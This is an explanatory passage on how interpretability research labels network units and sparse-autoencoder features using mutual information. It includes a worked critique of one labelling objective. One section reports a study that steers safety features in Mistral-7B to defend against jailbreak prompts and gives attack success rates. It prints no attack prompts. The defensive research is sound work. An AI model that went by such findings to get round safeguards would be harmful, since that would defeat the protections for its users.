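Despite these difficulties, researchers use mutual information to decide what individual units represent. In *Opening the black box of neural nets*, Roxlo and Reece (2018) trained networks to distinguish simulated collisions that produce top quarks from those that produce their hypothetical partners, called stops. Physicists had already designed variables for this task. To find out whether the networks had learned them, Roxlo and Reece calculated the mutual information between each hidden unit and each variable, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. The result is 1 when the unit and the variable determine each other and 0 when they are independent.

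For heavy stops, some units had high mutual information with mT2, a variable physicists had designed to separate the two kinds of event. But the network appeared to have learned a simpler rule, selecting events in which the missing momentum pointed away from both detected leptons (electrons or muons). Labelling a unit "mT2" would have correctly described a statistical relationship but misled readers about what the unit computed. Roxlo and Reece found the simpler pattern with other methods, including replacing one input value at a time and recording how much a unit's output changed.

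In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to every layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. They sampled 250 units per layer, recorded their responses to 1,500 photographs, and sorted activations and image properties into 20 bins each. They corrected the mutual information estimates for limited sampling and divided them by the entropy of the image property.

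| Property | Information in the trained network | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Falls from layer to layer | Large loss in the first layer |
| Contrast | Peaks in the third convolutional layer | Higher early on, lower in late layers |
| Orientation of main edge | Peaks in the fifth convolutional layer | Rise and fall absent without training |

Unlike the information in whole layers, the binned information in single units can rank layers, because one unit's bin does not identify the image. But it has to be compared with its value in an untrained network. In the first layer, units with random weights carried much more information about brightness than trained units did. Random weights in a small patch often have the same sign, so the unit's activation varies with the total light. A rule that labelled units by mutual information could therefore label many units in an untrained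 network "brightness", although they were never trained to detect it. A fall in single-unit information also doesn't show that the layer has lost information about the property, since a combination of units may still encode it.

### Labels for the features of sparse autoencoders

In large language models, researchers now often label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Each feature divides activation space into a region where it is active and a region where it is inactive, and its label is a claim about what the active region represents. To choose a label, researchers usually collect the text passages that activate the feature most strongly and summarize them.

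Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that this method favours repeated phrases over topics. A text has one topic but many small linguistic patterns, so the patterns dominate the strongest examples. One feature, for instance, had the explanation "Repetition of the word 'again'". They proposed choosing words from a fixed vocabulary instead, so as to maximize the mutual information between the chosen words and whatever the feature encodes. After some simplifying assumptions, the objective for feature c is to find the set of words w with the highest total of

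p(w|c) log p(c|w)

Both probabilities come from the dot product between the feature's vector and the word's output embedding, the vector that the model uses to score that word as the next one. They exponentiate the dot product, then divide by the total over all words to get p(w|c), or by the total over all features to get p(c|w). Unlike Azhar's calculation, this one uses no inputs, and the label reflects which words the feature would make more likely if its vector went straight to the output.

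The purpose of p(c|w) is to penalize words that have large dot products with every feature. In the following hypothetical example, with three words and three features, the first three columns are exponentiated dot products.

| Word | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | p(word\|1) | p(1\|word) | Objective as printed (bits) | With p(1) included (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.33 | −0.87 | −0.07 |
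| rescue | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.75 | −0.17 | **+0.43** |
| music | 1 | 12 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | **−0.14** | −0.09 |

Choosing the word with the largest dot product would label feature 1 "the", which is equally strong for all three features. The objective avoids this, but in its printed form it chooses "music", which has almost nothing to do with the feature. Every term is zero or negative, so a word with a very small p(w|c) scores well. The problem disappears if one divides p(c|w) by the feature's overall probability, p(c), before taking the logarithm:

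p(w|c) log [ p(c|w) / p(c) ]

This is the word's contribution to mutual information, divided by a constant, and it selects "rescue". It has the same form as Azhar's rule, with words in place of input classes. Wu and colleagues' published word lists are mostly sensible, so their actual calculation may not have had this problem.

They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared their method with TopAct, which collects the passages that activate a feature most, and N2G, which masks the words in those passages that contribute little. A second language model summarized each explanation and judged, in a separate session, whether the words or passages fitted the summary. The table shows the share that it rated in the top two of four levels.

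| Method | Features active in the validation text | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| TopAct | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| N2G | 38.8% | 15.1% |

The large differences in the right-hand column arise mainly because TopAct and N2G cannot explain a feature that never becomes active in the validation text, while the mutual-information method needs only the feature's vector. Among active features, the mutual-information method outperforms TopAct by 8 percentage points. The test measures whether an explanation is coherent, not whether it is correct, so ten words about emergencies would score well even if the feature were active only in recipes.

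### Steering with the labels

A stricter test, called steering, is to change a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. Wu and colleagues tried to use steering to protect the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain harmful answers that it should refuse. They used a language model to select 48 features for harmful topics and 141 for safety, based on the labels. They then erased the harmful-topic features whenever these were active, kept the safety features active at a fixed level, or did both. They compared the results with Self-Reminder, a prompt that reminds the model to answer responsibly.

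| Intervention | Successful attacks | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 6.5 |
| Erase harmful features | 81.0% | 5.9 |
| Activate safety features | 73.2% | 6.0 |
| Both | 72.8% | 5.9 |
| Self-Reminder prompt | 73.0% | 6.3 |

The safety labels predicted the direction of the effect, though the improvement was modest and about the same as that from the prompt. The harmful labels did not predict the effect of erasing those features, which should have prevented more than a handful of harmful answers if the model relied on them to write such answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that awareness of safety matters more than forgetting harmful content. But the result could also mean that other features carried the same information or that the labels were wrong.

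The source of the labels made a difference. When the researchers chose safety features using the other methods' explanations, attacks succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time with N2G and 83.0 per cent with TopAct. One N2G feature in the safety set had the summary "Locking mechanisms or security systems" but came from repeated uses of the word "lock".

All of the results above come from layer 8 of 32. With safety features from layers 16 and 24 instead, attacks succeeded 83.6 and 82.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. Wu and colleagues suggest that changes in later layers come too late to alter the response. If so, an accurate label for what a feature encodes may not be enough to predict what changing the feature will do, because the effect depends on the layers that follow.

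The experiment cannot show how many of the 141 labels were right. The intervention removed the current activity of all the safety features and added a multiple of their average vector, so it tested the features only as a group, and a few well-labelled ones could have produced the whole effect. The researchers also did not report a control with 141 random features.

Evidence from other autoencoders also suggests that how interpretable a feature is only weakly predicts how well it steers the model. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compared 90 sparse autoencoders, trained on three language models with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. It ranked them by how interpretable their features were and by how well those features worked for steering, and found only a relatively weak positive association between the two rankings. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues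 that the features do work for steering if one selects the right ones, which again means that an interpretable label is not enough.

How a label is chosen may explain part of the gap. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that a label based on the texts that most activate a feature may name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis". Such a label describes when the feature is active, but steering depends on what later layers do with it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that explanations based on a feature's relation to output words have shown more promise for understanding behaviour than those based on inputs. Wu and colleagues' labels are based on outputs, so their advantage in steering may come more from output embeddings than from mutual information. To test this, their objective would have to be compared with a simple ranking of output words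 on the same steering task, but their baselines did not include such a ranking.
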